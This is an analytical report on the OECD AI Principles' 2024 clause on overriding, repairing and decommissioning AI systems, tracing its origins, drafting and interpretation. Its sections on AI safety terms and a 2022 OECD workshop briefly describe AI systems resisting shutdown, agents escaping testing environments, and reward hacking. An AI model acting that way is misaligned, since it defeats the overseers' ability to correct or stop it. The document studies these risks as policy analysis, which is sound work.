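# The 2024 revision of the OECD AI Principles and its clause on overriding, repairing and decommissioning AI systems

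## The OECD AI Principles and what changed in May 2024

The OECD AI Principles are a non-binding international standard for developing and using artificial intelligence (AI). Governments first agreed on them in May 2019 through the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). They form the core of its *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), which the OECD describes as the first intergovernmental standard on AI. The OECD revised the text on 3 May 2024. One addition was Principle 1.4(b), a single sentence under which there should be mechanisms to override, repair or safely decommission AI systems that risk causing undue harm or show undesired behaviour. This override clause gives governments common wording for an old engineering question, whether people can still step in when a system goes wrong.

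### A political commitment without legal force

The OECD is a forum of 38 member countries, most of them wealthy, whose governments compare policies and negotiate common standards. The European Union takes part in its work without being a member. The OECD's Council, made up of the member governments, can adopt Decisions, which legally bind every member that did not abstain when the Council adopted them. It can also adopt Recommendations, which are not legally binding. The OECD describes a Recommendation as a political commitment to the principles in the text, with an expectation that the governments supporting it, called "Adherents", will do their best to put them into practice. Countries outside the OECD can also become Adherents.

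A government that ignores the override clause breaks no law and faces no penalty under the Recommendation. The Council relies instead on reviews by the Digital Policy Committee, the OECD body in charge of the text. The committee must report on how Adherents are implementing the Recommendation within five years of the revision, by May 2029, and at least every ten years after that.

The value of such a commitment is hard to judge in general. In its annual update on standard-setting, the OECD (2025) counted 270 legal instruments in force, the vast majority of them non-binding. It attributed their "high level of implementation" to the evidence behind them, adoption by consensus, and follow-up through toolkits and periodic reviews. This is the OECD's assessment of its own work, and the same update includes exceptions. For instance, when the OECD reviewed a 1979 Recommendation on environmental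 assessment in 2024, some Adherents still had important gaps in applying it. There is also a case for leaving the AI text non-binding, since, as Giardini and Fritz (2024) point out in *The 2024 update to the OECD AI Principles*, this leaves governments free to tailor the principles to their own regulation.

### Five principles and five recommendations

The Recommendation has two substantive parts. The first holds five principles for what the OECD calls trustworthy AI:

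- 1.1, inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being
- 1.2, respect for human rights, democratic values and the rule of law, with fairness and privacy counted among them
- 1.3, transparency and explainability
- 1.4, robustness, security and safety
- 1.5, accountability

In this part the Council asks Adherents to promote and implement the principles, and calls directly on "AI actors" to do so according to their roles. An AI actor is anyone with an active role in an AI system's lifecycle, including the organisations and individuals that deploy or operate it. Companies are AI actors but cannot be Adherents, so for them the text is an appeal unless a government bases rules on it.

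The second part makes five recommendations to governments only. They cover investment in AI research (2.1), an inclusive "ecosystem" of data and computing infrastructure (2.2), a policy environment that works across borders (2.3), skills and the labour market (2.4), and international co-operation (2.5).

The override clause is in the first part, under robustness, security and safety. The Council stresses that the principles are complementary and that readers should consider them as a whole, so the clause should be read with Principle 1.2, which also deals with human oversight, and Principle 1.5, which covers who is accountable for a system's proper functioning.

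### Three versions and a growing list of governments

The OECD Council adopted the Recommendation on 22 May 2019, after more than 50 experts from government, industry, civil society, trade unions and academia had worked on the principles over four meetings. A month later, G20 leaders welcomed a set of AI principles drawn from it. On 8 November 2023 the Council changed only the definition of an AI system, partly to make clear that it covers generative AI, which produces content such as text and images. The Council made wider revisions on 3 May 2024, following a five-year review. The OECD (2024) told the Council that the review had found the text "fit for purpose overall" but that it could be updated for generative AI and other developments.

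The AI Principles initially had 42 signatories, according to Agence Europe's *OECD adopts recommendation on ethical dimension of artificial intelligence* (2019). These were the 36 countries that were then OECD members and six others, and they included the United States but not China. By December 2023, according to the OECD's review, there were 46 signatories, made up of 38 members and eight non-members (Argentina, Brazil, Egypt, Malta, Peru, Romania, Singapore and Ukraine). The European Union then joined in its own right, and the OECD's press release on the revision (2024) gave the total as 47.

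The Principles now probably have 48 adherents. The OECD's overview page still gave 47 in August 2026, but that figure seems out of date because Saudi Arabia joined in June 2025. Saudi Gazette, in *Saudi Arabia joins OECD Recommendation on AI* (2025), listed the country among ten "non-OECD member states" that had joined. The eight earlier non-members, the European Union and Saudi Arabia make ten, and adding the 38 OECD members gives 48. If the newspaper counted only states, and so excluded the European Union, one more government must have joined and the total would be 49.

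### Principle 1.4 before and after

A 2020 printing of the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) contains the original wording. Comparing it with the current text shows that the Council kept the first paragraph of Principle 1.4 almost unchanged and replaced the other two.

| Provision | 2019 | Since 3 May 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4(a) | AI systems should be robust, secure and safe throughout their lifecycle and pose no unreasonable safety risk | The same, with security risks added |
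| 1.4(b) | AI actors should ensure traceability | The override clause |
| 1.4(c) | AI actors should manage risks systematically in each phase of the lifecycle | Mechanisms to strengthen information integrity, with respect for freedom of expression |
| 1.5 | A single sentence making AI actors accountable | The same sentence as 1.5(a), traceability as 1.5(b), an expanded text on risk management as 1.5(c) |

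The override clause is a single sentence: "Mechanisms should be in place, as appropriate, to ensure that if AI systems risk ..."

The Recommendation does not define the three verbs. In ordinary usage, to override a system is to interrupt it, or to set aside or replace its output or action, while it is in use. To repair it is to change it to stop harmful or undesired behaviour, and to decommission it is to withdraw it from operation permanently.

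The exact wording matters because the OECD's own summaries depart from it. In its press release, the OECD wrote of "robust mechanisms and safeguards", but the clause contains neither "robust" nor "safeguards". The background note printed with the Recommendation refers to systems being overridden, repaired or decommissioned "by human interaction", a phrase that is also missing from the clause. The OECD warns at the front of the document that such additional material does not necessarily reflect the official views of its member countries. The note is useful evidence of what the drafters had in mind, but the governments did not adopt it as part of the principle.

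The other new clause, Principle 1.4(c), concerns information integrity, roughly the reliability of the information that people receive. The OECD added it with generative AI and the spread of false or misleading content in mind. Mechanisms for information integrity should be in place "where technically feasible", whereas those for overriding, repairing and decommissioning AI systems should be in place "as appropriate". The override clause has no express exception for technical difficulty, although a developer could argue that "as appropriate" allows one.

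The two provisions that these additions replaced, on traceability and risk management, moved to Principle 1.5, which the OECD's review called the most appropriate place for them. Traceability means keeping track of the datasets, processes and decisions in a system's lifecycle, so that others can later analyse its outputs and get answers to their questions. Risk management means identifying and dealing with risks in every phase of that lifecycle. The revision also expanded the text on risk management, which now mentions responsible business conduct and co-operation with suppliers and users, and includes human rights, labour rights and intellectual property in its list of risks.

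The label "Principle 1.4(b)" has therefore changed meaning, and in anything written before May 2024 it refers to traceability. The move also affects anyone who sorts national rules by OECD principle, as Giardini and Fritz do with a set of 74 regulatory requirements. After they moved the risk-related requirements to match the new text, accountability covered 32 percent of the rules they found, and the share under Principle 1.4 fell. The requirements they name as now belonging to 1.4 concern data security and incident notification, not the ability to override a system or shut it down.

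### The other changes of 2024

The Council replaced "human determination" in Principle 1.2, its example of a safeguard that AI actors should provide, with "human agency and oversight". The explicit mention of oversight matters for the override clause because someone usually has to notice a problem before anyone can override the system. Principle 1.2 also has a new heading and now covers intentional and unintentional misuse, uses outside a system's intended purpose, and misinformation and disinformation amplified by AI. Principle 1.1 now refers to environmental sustainability. Under Principle 1.3, AI actors should also give information about a system's capabilities and limitations and, where feasible and useful, about the sources of its data. Additions to the section for governments include open-source tools, social protection for displaced workers and co-operation between jurisdictions to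 make their rules compatible.

The current text on transparency replaces the 2019 word "outcome" with "output". It also changes the purpose of "plain and easy-to-understand information" from helping people challenge a result to helping them understand it. These changes are easy to misread, and Giardini and Fritz, in an otherwise good comparison, report both in reverse.

The definition of the AI system lifecycle also changed. In 2019 the OECD listed four phases, ending with operation and monitoring, and mentioned retirement only as a decision someone might make during that last phase. The current list ends with a separate phase, "retire/decommission". In its review, the OECD described the simpler, one-level list as clearer but the same in substance. The change still helps the override clause slightly, because Principle 1.5(c) asks for risk management in each phase of the lifecycle and decommissioning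 is now clearly one of them.

The current Recommendation has five principles and five recommendations, as it did in 2019, and the OECD gives the same numbers on its web page *Shaping a human-centric approach to artificial intelligence*. Some compliance guides wrongly state that the 2024 revision raised the number of principles from five to seven. The error may come from the background note, which lists seven aims of the 2024 update, or from counting the two new paragraphs of Principle 1.4 as separate principles. A count of ten is legitimate, because in its 2024 review the OECD used "OECD AI Principles" for the five principles and the five recommendations together.

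### Four terms from AI safety

Four terms from AI safety research are useful for judging what the override clause achieves. None of them appears in the ten principles and recommendations.

A system is controllable if a human or other outside agent can intervene in how it functions. An industrial robot with a working emergency stop is controllable in at least that respect. Controllability is a matter of degree, since an operator may be able to halt a system but not correct it.

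Corrigibility is a system's disposition to accept correction or shutdown without resisting. It matters most for systems that plan and act on their own, because they could treat a shutdown as an obstacle to finishing their task. The presence of a stop button does not show how a system will behave when someone tries to use it.

Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop an AI system. The OECD's *How can policymakers manage AI risks under uncertainty?* links the recently intensified debate about AI risks to incidents in which autonomous AI agents escaped their testing environments. Such an escape may not be a loss of control if the operators can still find the agent and shut it down.

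Alignment is the fit between the objective a system pursues and what its designers or users intend, and misalignment is a gap between the two. A news app that maximises clicks when its owners wanted well-informed readers is misaligned, but it may still be fully controllable if the owners can switch it off whenever they like.

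## Where the override clause came from

The OECD explained the override clause in a report to its Council dated 24 April 2024, nine days before ministers adopted the revised text. It cited the debate about people losing control of AI systems, which had been prominent at the AI Safety Summit in the United Kingdom in November 2023. The underlying idea dates back to at least 2016, when Japan proposed a principle of controllability to the G7. In 2018, civil society groups called for a duty to terminate systems that people could no longer control. The 2019 Principles included neither proposal, and the OECD did not credit them when it explained the new clause.

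### Japan's principle of controllability

At a G7 meeting in April 2016, Sanae Takaichi, then Japan's communications minister, asked the member countries to lead international discussions on guidelines for AI research and development. The other governments agreed, according to *Towards AI Network Society* (Tsuchiya, 2018), a presentation by an official of her ministry, the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications. The ministry's one-page handout for the meeting, *Proposal of Discussion toward Formulation of AI R&D Guideline*, listed eight possible principles, including "Ensuring controllability of the AI network system by humans". The ministry suggested referring to the OECD's guidelines on privacy and security.

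The ministry's expert group, the Conference toward AI Network Society, published draft guidelines in July 2017. By then there were nine principles, and the one on controllability now read, "Developers should pay attention to the controllability of AI systems." It does not define controllability. The practical content is in the accompanying comments, which Kozuka stresses in *Japan's Response to New Technologies* are an integral part of the guidelines. The comments encourage developers to verify and validate a system before real-world use, and to consider human supervision and countermeasures such as shutting the system down or cutting it off from the network.

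"Pay attention to" is much weaker than "ensuring", and the later sentence also dropped the words "by humans". The change fits the approach of the draft, which the expert group intended as non-binding "soft law" that would not burden developers excessively. But the comments contain the core of the later override clause, the idea that someone should think about how to stop a system before it goes wrong.

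*AI R&D Guidelines*, an entry in the OECD's database of national policies, describes the Japanese text as a basis for international discussions at the G7 and the OECD. The ministry and the OECD held a joint conference on AI in Paris in October 2017. That December, a Japanese vice-minister named loss of control among the risks that needed international discussion, according to Intellectual Property Watch's *Artificial Intelligence Holds Enticing Promise, Needs Framework, Say OECD, Microsoft, IEEE* (2018). Jerry Sheehan, the OECD's director for science, technology and innovation, later told the magazine Japan SPOTLIGHT that the organisation's AI work had begun in 2016 "with a good push from Japan".

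Japan therefore helped start the process that led to the Principles, and the OECD had a text on controllability available when it began drafting. But none of this shows that anyone went back to that text in 2024.

The 2019 Recommendation has clear counterparts to several of the Japanese principles, including transparency, safety, security, privacy and accountability, but not to controllability. The nearest equivalent was the "capacity for human determination" in Principle 1.2. The OECD does not explain the omission in its background note on the Recommendation. The drafters may have thought that human determination and risk management covered the subject well enough.

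### A duty to terminate

In October 2018, while the OECD's expert group was at work, a civil society coalition called The Public Voice went further than Japan had. The last of the twelve rights, obligations and prohibitions in its *Universal Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence* (2018) is a "termination obligation", which requires an institution that has established an AI system to terminate it "if human control of the system is no longer possible". In an explanatory memorandum, The Public Voice called this "the ultimate statement of accountability for an AI system" and said the obligation presumes that systems must remain within human control.

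This is stricter than the OECD's clause because it names the party that must act and requires that party to switch the system off, whereas the OECD asks only for mechanisms that make this possible. It is also much narrower, because it does not include repair and applies only after control has been lost.

That condition is a practical problem because an institution that has lost control of a system may also have lost the ability to terminate it. An earlier draft, which the US advocacy group EPIC had on its website, partly avoided this by requiring termination if the institution "will lose control of the system". The OECD's clause handles the problem better because it calls for mechanisms to be in place beforehand and covers systems that merely risk causing undue harm.

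The documented link between these guidelines and the OECD is limited. Six days before the guidelines came out, CSISAC, the council through which civil society groups advise the OECD on digital policy, announced that it would use them as its main reference on AI and planned to propose them as a reference for OECD policy (CSISAC, *Universal Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence*, 2018). This shows what the civil society advisers intended to ask for, but not how the drafters responded. Business and trade unions also had members in the expert group, but the OECD's background note does not separate their requests from those of the other experts.

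The OECD may have taken one phrase in the 2019 text from the civil society proposal. The Universal Guidelines include a "right to human determination", meaning a final decision made by a person, and "human determination" also appears in the 2019 version of Principle 1.2. The phrase is unusual enough to make borrowing plausible, although the two groups could have arrived at it separately. In 2024 the Council removed the phrase and added a clause much closer to the termination obligation it had passed over in 2019.

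### Two American texts with similar wording

The closest parallels to the wording of the override clause come from the US government. In February 2020 the Department of Defense adopted five ethical principles for its own use of AI. The "governable" principle commits the department to building systems that can detect and avoid unintended consequences, and that it can disengage or deactivate if they show unintended behaviour.

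The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency, published its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. This is a voluntary guide for organisations that develop or use AI, and two of its provisions are relevant:

- Manage 2.4 concerns mechanisms to supersede, disengage or deactivate AI systems whose performance or outcomes are inconsistent with their intended use. It also expects organisations to assign responsibility for using those mechanisms.
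- Govern 1.7 concerns processes for decommissioning and phasing out AI systems safely, without increasing risks or making the organisation less trustworthy.

Together these two provisions contain most of the OECD's sentence (mechanisms that are in place, the ability to set a system aside, and safe decommissioning), but neither mentions repair.

The OECD knew of NIST's framework. In its report to the Council, it cited the framework when discussing the phases of an AI system's lifecycle and the importance of privacy, and it noted that NIST had used the OECD's system for classifying AI. It did not cite the framework in the passage on the override clause. The OECD may have borrowed wording from it, but engineers and safety specialists use this vocabulary so widely that the similarity is weak evidence of borrowing. The only evidence that the OECD drew on the Defense Department's principle is that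 principle's resemblance to the clause.

| Text | When it applies | What it calls for | Link to the OECD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan's draft guidelines (2017) | No specific trigger in the principle | Attention to controllability, with shutdown and disconnection as examples | Written for discussion at the G7 and the OECD |
| Universal Guidelines (2018) | Human control is no longer possible | Termination | Civil society advisers planned to propose them as a reference |
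| US Defense Department (2020) | Unintended behaviour | Ability to disengage or deactivate | Resemblance only |
| NIST framework (2023) | Results inconsistent with intended use; end of a system's life | Superseding, disengaging or deactivating; safe decommissioning | The OECD cited the framework on other subjects |
| Override clause (2024) | Risk of undue harm, or undesired behaviour | Overriding, repairing or safely decommissioning | Adopted by the OECD Council |

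### The workshop of October 2022

The OECD was discussing more extreme risks from AI well before the UK summit. On 20 October 2022, about six weeks before the release of ChatGPT, its AI Unit and its Strategic Foresight Unit held a closed workshop on future risks. The workshop was part of an OECD initiative on "emerging global existential risks", meaning risks that could threaten humanity's survival or permanently ruin its prospects.

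The OECD summary of the meeting lists eleven outside experts and nine OECD staff members as participants. Four of the outside experts worked at AI companies: Jack Clark at Anthropic, Jade Leung at OpenAI, and Joslyn Barnhart and Rohin Shah at DeepMind. The others came from universities, think tanks and non-profit organisations, and included Helen Toner of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Jess Whittlestone of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience and Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute. The meeting followed the Chatham House rule, which lets participants use what they hear but not reveal who said it, so the summary does not attribute views to individuals.

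The experts expected an important step towards artificial general intelligence, or AI with abilities as broad as a person's, once developers combined large models with reinforcement learning and let them act directly on the world, for example through the internet. Reinforcement learning trains a system by rewarding desirable actions and penalising undesired ones. The combined systems could become "active" agents that carry out tasks for people, but their results might not match their users' intentions. AI agents much like these are now in common use, and this mismatch is one of the main worries about them.

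The experts listed alignment among the unsolved problems. They said there were no robust methods for ensuring that a system's outputs matched its user's goals or broader human values, and that people could not explain how AI systems arrived at particular outputs. They also mentioned "reward hacking", in which a system exploits a badly specified reward instead of doing what its designers wanted. They thought the narrow systems of 2022 already showed small-scale versions of the problems researchers feared in more general AI.

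The participating experts agreed that future AI could produce critical risks, potentially including existential ones, and that these deserved governments' attention. They thought both narrow and general systems could pose such risks. Since many of the risks would grow steadily as systems became more capable and more widely used, the experts wanted governments to address them early. But they acknowledged that the size of the risks was very poorly understood.

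This agreement is weak evidence of what AI experts in general believed. The OECD noted that it had drawn the group from people focused on long-term risks and would seek broader input later. No government officials, trade unions or consumer groups attended.

The workshop is also only indirect evidence about the origin of the override clause. Its participants called for monitoring AI progress, tracking incidents, and developing good practices for safety and deployment, but the summary records no proposal for a way to override systems or shut them down. The OECD did not list the workshop among the sources of its 2024 report to the Council. The meeting does show that Karine Perset, the head of the OECD's AI Unit, and several colleagues had heard the case for taking alignment and extreme risks seriously more than a year before the revision. In April 2023 the OECD set up a standing expert group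 on "AI Futures" to help governments anticipate developments in the technology.

### The reasoning in the Council report

The report to the Council, C/MIN(2024)17, presented the results of the five-year review. The whole justification for the override clause is a single sentence in paragraph 51. The OECD cited discussions of the "potential risk of humans losing control over AI systems", which it called a key topic at the UK summit and at the summits then planned for Korea and France. In light of these discussions, it suggested that Principle 1.4 could mention mechanisms for overriding, repairing or decommissioning systems.

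This is the best evidence of why the clause exists, because it comes from the formal document that the OECD put before governments with the revision. It links the clause directly to loss of control, but the argument has little support. It cites only the Bletchley Declaration, which governments agreed at the UK summit. The OECD gave no example of a system that people had been unable to stop and did not explain why these three measures were the right response.

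The review of Principle 1.4 also provided little practical experience to build on. The OECD's examples of how governments were implementing the principle were impact assessments in Canada and Mexico, work on data records in Türkiye and the United States, and laws on self-driving cars in six countries. Some of those laws may well include rules on human intervention, but the OECD described them only as defining how self-driving cars could use national roads. The clause therefore responded to a new international debate more than it summarized what governments had already learned.

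The report is also inconsistent about the purpose of the new text. Paragraph 52, which sums up the proposed changes to Principle 1.4, mentions only mechanisms "to retire AI systems" that risk undue harm or show undesired behaviour, and omits overriding and repairing. The executive summary and conclusions refer more broadly to mechanisms to address potential harm or undesired behaviour throughout the lifecycle. Paragraph 52 is probably just a loose summary, since paragraph 51 and the adopted clause both name all three measures. But a reader who relied on it would think the clause was only about withdrawing bad systems, when it also covers stopping them temporarily and fixing them.

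### From the proposal to the adopted text

The wording in paragraph 51 is close to the final version, but the sentence in the OECD's *Revised Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2024) differs in three ways.

The most important difference is the addition of "as appropriate". The proposed wording already ended with "as needed", which leaves room for judgement about when to use a mechanism. "As appropriate" also leaves room for judgement about whether to have one at all. It seems reasonable for a developer to argue that a simple spam filter needs no special arrangements, but the developer of a more dangerous system could try the same argument.

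The other added word, "safely", makes the clause more demanding than the proposed wording, under which the ability to decommission a system would have been enough. The process should now also be safe, which matters if, for instance, a hospital or an electricity grid depends on the system. The word's position leaves it unclear whether it applies to decommissioning alone or to all three measures.

The grammar also changed slightly. The proposal concerned "AI systems that risk causing undue harm", which a reader could take to mean only systems already known to be risky. Under the adopted text, mechanisms should ensure that people can respond "if AI systems risk causing undue harm", which suggests more clearly that the mechanisms should exist before anyone knows which systems will cause trouble. The drafters may have intended no difference, but the new phrasing is better suited to unforeseen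 risks.

The OECD's Digital Policy Committee is a more likely source of the additions "as appropriate" and "safely" than a last-minute change by ministers. The Council of the European Union's *EU's adherence to the OECD Draft Recommendation on Artificial Intelligence* (2024) reports that the committee approved a draft of the revised Recommendation on 4 April 2024. EU governments examined that draft on 23 April and expressed no reservations about its substance. The report to the OECD Council is dated almost three weeks after the committee's approval but still describes what the principle "could include", so paragraph 51 may preserve an earlier form of the sentence. Confirming this would require the 4 April draft. It is also unclear which governments wanted each addition.

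### What governments said about the risks

The OECD had also asked governments for their views in a questionnaire, which it sent to the delegates of its working party on AI governance in December 2023, when there were 46 Adherents. Seventeen respondents chose the five greatest opportunities that generative AI offered their country or region, and only seven chose the five greatest risks. In both cases they chose from a list that the OECD had prepared.

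Respondents most often named disinformation and threats to cybersecurity as risks. Bias, discrimination and risks to safety also ranked high. Three governments added threats to security, damage to social cohesion, and threats to human rights and democratic processes. The OECD did not mention loss of control in its written summary of these answers.

The OECD overstated the evidence when it wrote that "most Adherents" saw cybersecurity and disinformation as the main risks. A majority of seven governments could be as few as four, less than a tenth of all Adherents. The question was also about generative AI, which naturally brings disinformation to mind, but the OECD presented the answers as views on "advanced AI systems" in general. So the results do not show that governments had dismissed the possibility of losing control.

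They help explain the two new clauses in Principle 1.4. The clause on information integrity responded to a danger governments themselves had named, while the override clause came more from the summit. "Risks to safety" could include systems that people cannot stop, but it could equally refer to ordinary accidents.

Alignment did come up in another part of the questionnaire. When the OECD asked about policy priorities for advanced AI, respondents rated governance and responsible use as most important, followed by the safety of people, the "alignment of AI systems objectives and human values" and data governance. The OECD did not say how many governments answered this question, but the result shows that alignment had become a familiar policy concern for at least some of them by the time of the review.

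Several governments also doubted that the Principles would be enough on their own and wanted regulation or other measures. One thought more work might be needed to assess how effective the Principles were against the risks of "frontier" systems, the most advanced AI models. It called for technical standards and better assurance techniques, which are ways of checking that a system is safe.

### Tangible or hypothetical risks

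*Evolving with innovation*, a post published on the OECD's AI policy website after the revision, describes the purpose of the changes quite differently. It presents the Principles as a response to "tangible AI risks", such as cybersecurity, misuse and breaches of privacy, and not to hypothetical scenarios. According to the post, the OECD deals with such scenarios in other ways, for instance by studying likely medium-term developments. The 2022 workshop would be an example of this work.

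This is hard to reconcile with paragraph 51. In early 2024, many people regarded humans losing control of AI as the kind of hypothetical scenario that the post excludes, yet it was the only reason the OECD gave its Council for adding the override clause. The Council report deserves more weight on this point because the blog post discusses the Principles in general without mentioning the clause, and carries a disclaimer that its opinions are not necessarily those of the OECD. The post is also not entirely consistent in excluding hypothetical scenarios, since elsewhere it praises the Principles as a framework for anticipating future risks.

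The post is more convincing about what the clause covers. A bank could apply it to a credit-scoring system that treats some customers unfairly, and a car maker could apply it to driving software that brakes for no reason. Neither case involves a loss of control, and both kinds of problem already existed in 2024. The most likely explanation is that worries about future systems put the clause on the agenda, and the drafters then worded it broadly enough to be useful for existing ones.

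## When the clause applies and who must act

The override clause applies when an AI system risks causing undue harm or exhibits undesired behaviour. The OECD defines neither phrase and does not specify who should provide the mechanisms or who should use them. Governments and companies can therefore apply the clause to very different systems, but they have to settle the details themselves. The clause also depends on someone noticing the problem, a condition the OECD leaves unstated.

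### Undue harm

The word "risk" means that this part of the clause applies before harm occurs. A real danger that a faulty diagnostic system will injure a patient is enough for a hospital to act. A system that is already doing harm also qualifies if the harm is likely to continue. Once the harm is over and cannot recur, there is nothing left to override, and the clause offers no compensation for those harmed.

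"Undue" implies that some harm is acceptable. The word can mean either excessive or unjustified, and harm can be one without being the other. If self-driving cars cause fewer deaths per kilometre than human drivers, the total harm may not be excessive. But a death from a fault that the manufacturer knew about and could easily have fixed would still be unjustified.

Principle 1.4(a) is the Recommendation's closest guide to when the override clause applies. Under this principle, AI systems should not pose "unreasonable" safety or security risks in normal use, foreseeable use or misuse, or other adverse conditions. On this reading, the override clause is a fallback for systems that do not meet that standard. But the clause does not limit "undue harm" to safety and security, so it could also cover a system that works reliably but discriminates against some of its users.

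The OECD had more exact vocabulary available. Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI incidents and related terms*, proposed definitions for use in reporting and monitoring. An AI incident is an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads to harm, directly or indirectly. An AI hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to an incident, and this includes near misses. Both definitions cover the same four groups of harm:

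- harm to people's health, including their mental health
- disruption of critical infrastructure
- violations of human rights, or of laws that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights
- harm to property, communities or the environment, including financial loss

| Term | Must harm have occurred? | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| AI incident | Yes | Any harm in the four groups |
| AI hazard | No | An incident is plausible |
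| "Risk causing undue harm" | No | The possible harm is undue |
| "Exhibit undesired behaviour" | No | Someone does not want the behaviour |

A system that risks causing undue harm is therefore close to what the OECD calls a hazard, but the thresholds differ. The definition of a hazard sets a minimum likelihood of harm, whether or not the harm would be acceptable. The override clause is limited to undue harm but sets no minimum likelihood. Read literally, it covers any system with even a tiny chance of causing such harm, which is probably most systems.

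One sensible limit would weigh probability and severity together, as Perset and Aranda do when they explain risk. A small chance of contaminating a city's water supply could then matter more than a large chance of sending out a few wrong bills.

The OECD's Digital Policy Committee approved the definitions on 14 March 2024, three weeks before it approved the draft revision of the Principles. The committee may have kept them out of the clause because they were still preliminary, or because they classify events, whereas the clause is about systems. Using them would have clarified the kinds of harm but not how much harm is too much, since Perset and Aranda let each jurisdiction choose which incidents and hazards to address and decide what makes an incident serious.

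### Undesired behaviour

A system can exhibit undesired behaviour without endangering anyone, as when a translation program starts to rhyme halfway through a business letter. This makes the clause much wider than the OECD's definitions of incident and hazard, which both depend on harm. The breadth is useful because odd but harmless behaviour can be an early sign of a serious fault, and possibly of misalignment. However, "exhibit" suggests that the behaviour must have appeared. A developer who only suspects that a system might misbehave would have to rely on the clause's wording about harm.

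The Council did not specify who must find the behaviour undesired. A system's developer, its deployer, its users and the people it affects will often disagree. For example, warehouse software that shortens workers' breaks may do what its developer and the employer intended, while the workers object.

The earlier texts from the US Defense Department and NIST avoided much of this difficulty by referring to unintended behaviour and intended use, which are both judged against the purpose the designers or the organisation had in mind. "Undesired" covers more, since people can come to dislike behaviour they intended, but it provides no such fixed standard.

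The text can be read as supporting the view that everyone's wishes count. The OECD defines stakeholders as all organisations and individuals involved in AI systems or affected by them, directly or indirectly, and the Council describes the principles as relevant to all stakeholders. Under Principle 1.3, people adversely affected by an AI system should also receive information that enables them to challenge its output.

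A more workable reading is that anyone's complaint can reveal undesired behaviour, but AI actors decide whether to respond. If one person's objection were decisive, a bank would have to intervene in its credit-scoring system every time a rejected loan applicant objected. Under Principle 1.2, AI actors should respect human rights, fairness and labour rights, which limits their discretion. But the clause does not give anyone else a say in the decision, so in practice whoever controls the mechanism will usually decide.

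### "As appropriate" and "as needed"

These two qualifiers leave AI actors to decide whether to have a mechanism and when to use it, but neither includes a standard for assessing those decisions.

Other principles are stricter. Under Principle 1.2(b), for instance, AI actors should provide safeguards that suit the context and are "consistent with the state of the art", so a critic can compare a company's safeguards with the best that others have built. The override clause contains no such standard, but Principle 1.5(a) may supply one indirectly, since it makes AI actors accountable for respecting all the preceding principles, consistent with the state of the art.

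"As appropriate" could also apply only to the kind of mechanism, so that every system needs one but a spam filter's can be much simpler than a power station's. This reading would make the clause stronger, but the grammar does not require it. On either reading, what is appropriate would presumably depend partly on how severe the possible harm is, whether anyone could reverse it, and how much the system does without a person's approval.

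"As needed" is justified because stopping a system can be dangerous if people depend on it, and a spelling mistake in a hospital's scheduling software is no reason to shut it down. The phrase also lets AI actors choose between the three remedies, as does the "and/or" that connects them. But it leaves open how quickly they should respond and how sure they must be that something is wrong. Together, "as appropriate" and "as needed" allow an unwilling company to do very little. It can decide that a mechanism would not be appropriate, or build one and never find that it needs to use it.

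### Who should provide the mechanisms

Principle 1.4 is the only one of the five principles that does not name a responsible party. The Council addresses Principle 1.1 to stakeholders and Principles 1.2, 1.3 and 1.5 to AI actors, but Principle 1.4 uses only phrases such as "AI systems should be" and "mechanisms should be in place". The 2019 version of Principle 1.4 named AI actors only in its paragraphs on traceability and risk management, which the Council moved to Principle 1.5 in the 2024 revision.

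The rest of the Recommendation partly fills this gap. The Council calls on all AI actors to implement the principles "according to their respective roles". Under Principle 1.5(c), on risk management, what they should do also depends on the context and "their ability to act". Ability to act is a sensible test for the override clause too, because it places responsibility on those who can do something about a problem.

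Take a hospital that buys an AI system for deciding which emergency patients doctors should see first. The duties might fall as follows:

- **The developer** is usually the only party that can change the underlying model. It should build in a way to interrupt the system, correct faults and tell the hospital about known limitations.
- **The deployer**, in this case the hospital, decides what the system may do and who may overrule it. It should train its staff and have another way to rank patients if the system is out of use.
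- **The operator**, perhaps the nurse in charge of the shift, sees the system at work. That person should be able to set aside a bad ranking straight away and report it.

This division is an inference, since the Recommendation does not define these three roles or assign tasks to them. The arrangement can fail if the developer builds a stop function that only administrators can reach and the hospital assumes that the nurse can use it. Both have then done something towards the clause, but nobody on the ward can stop the system at night. Co-operation between AI actors would help, but Principle 1.5(c) includes it only "as appropriate".

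It is unclear whether the clause applies to ordinary users. AI actors include individuals who "operate" AI, which could cover someone who runs an AI agent on a personal computer. But Principle 1.5(c) lists "AI system users" separately from AI actors, which suggests that using a system does not make a person responsible for it. That reading seems right for this clause, because a person who types a question into a chatbot can close the window but cannot repair the system or withdraw it from service.

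An Adherent government could also pass a law stating which company must provide a mechanism and who must be ready to use it. Without such rules, the parties have to divide the work by contract or habit.

### Human intervention and automatic safeguards

The words "by human interaction" are in the OECD's background note but not in the clause. Shavine Menaf's *OECD Revises its AI principles in the Era of Generative AI Proliferation* similarly says the clause calls for "human intervention". It also uses the phrase "robust mechanisms and safeguards" from the OECD's press release, so Menaf probably relied on the OECD's summaries.

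The difference affects automatic safeguards, such as a trading program that stops when its losses reach a set limit or a factory robot that freezes when a sensor detects a hand. Both safeguards count as mechanisms under the clause, but under the note they might count only if a person could also step in.

The adopted wording is better on this point, because some systems act too quickly for people to react. But an automatic safeguard responds only to the kinds of trouble its designers anticipated, and someone has to decide what behaviour is undesired in the first place. Principle 1.2(b) partly covers this by including a "capacity for human agency and oversight" among the safeguards AI actors should implement. Read together, the two principles favour automatic protection where speed matters, with a person able to intervene when it fails. If the safeguard is itself an AI system, such as a model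 that checks another model's actions, the override clause applies to it too.

### Satisfied operators and flattering chatbots

A navigation app working as designed can send commuters through a quiet residential street, saving drivers time but exposing residents to more noise, pollution and danger. If the residents' health suffered, the OECD's definition of an AI incident would cover the case, because it includes harm from the use of a system as well as from malfunctions.

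The override clause applies if the harm to the residents is undue, and they clearly do not want the app to behave this way. But the residents are stakeholders, not AI actors, and the clause gives them no way to trigger the mechanism. The company may be well able to change the routes but have no reason to. Any pressure to do so has to come from elsewhere, such as the city government.

The problem is worse if the operator intends the harm. A fraudster who uses a voice-cloning program to impersonate people's relatives will not override it. Principles 1.2 and 1.4(a) both mention misuse, so the program's developer, or a company that hosts it, should be able to step in.

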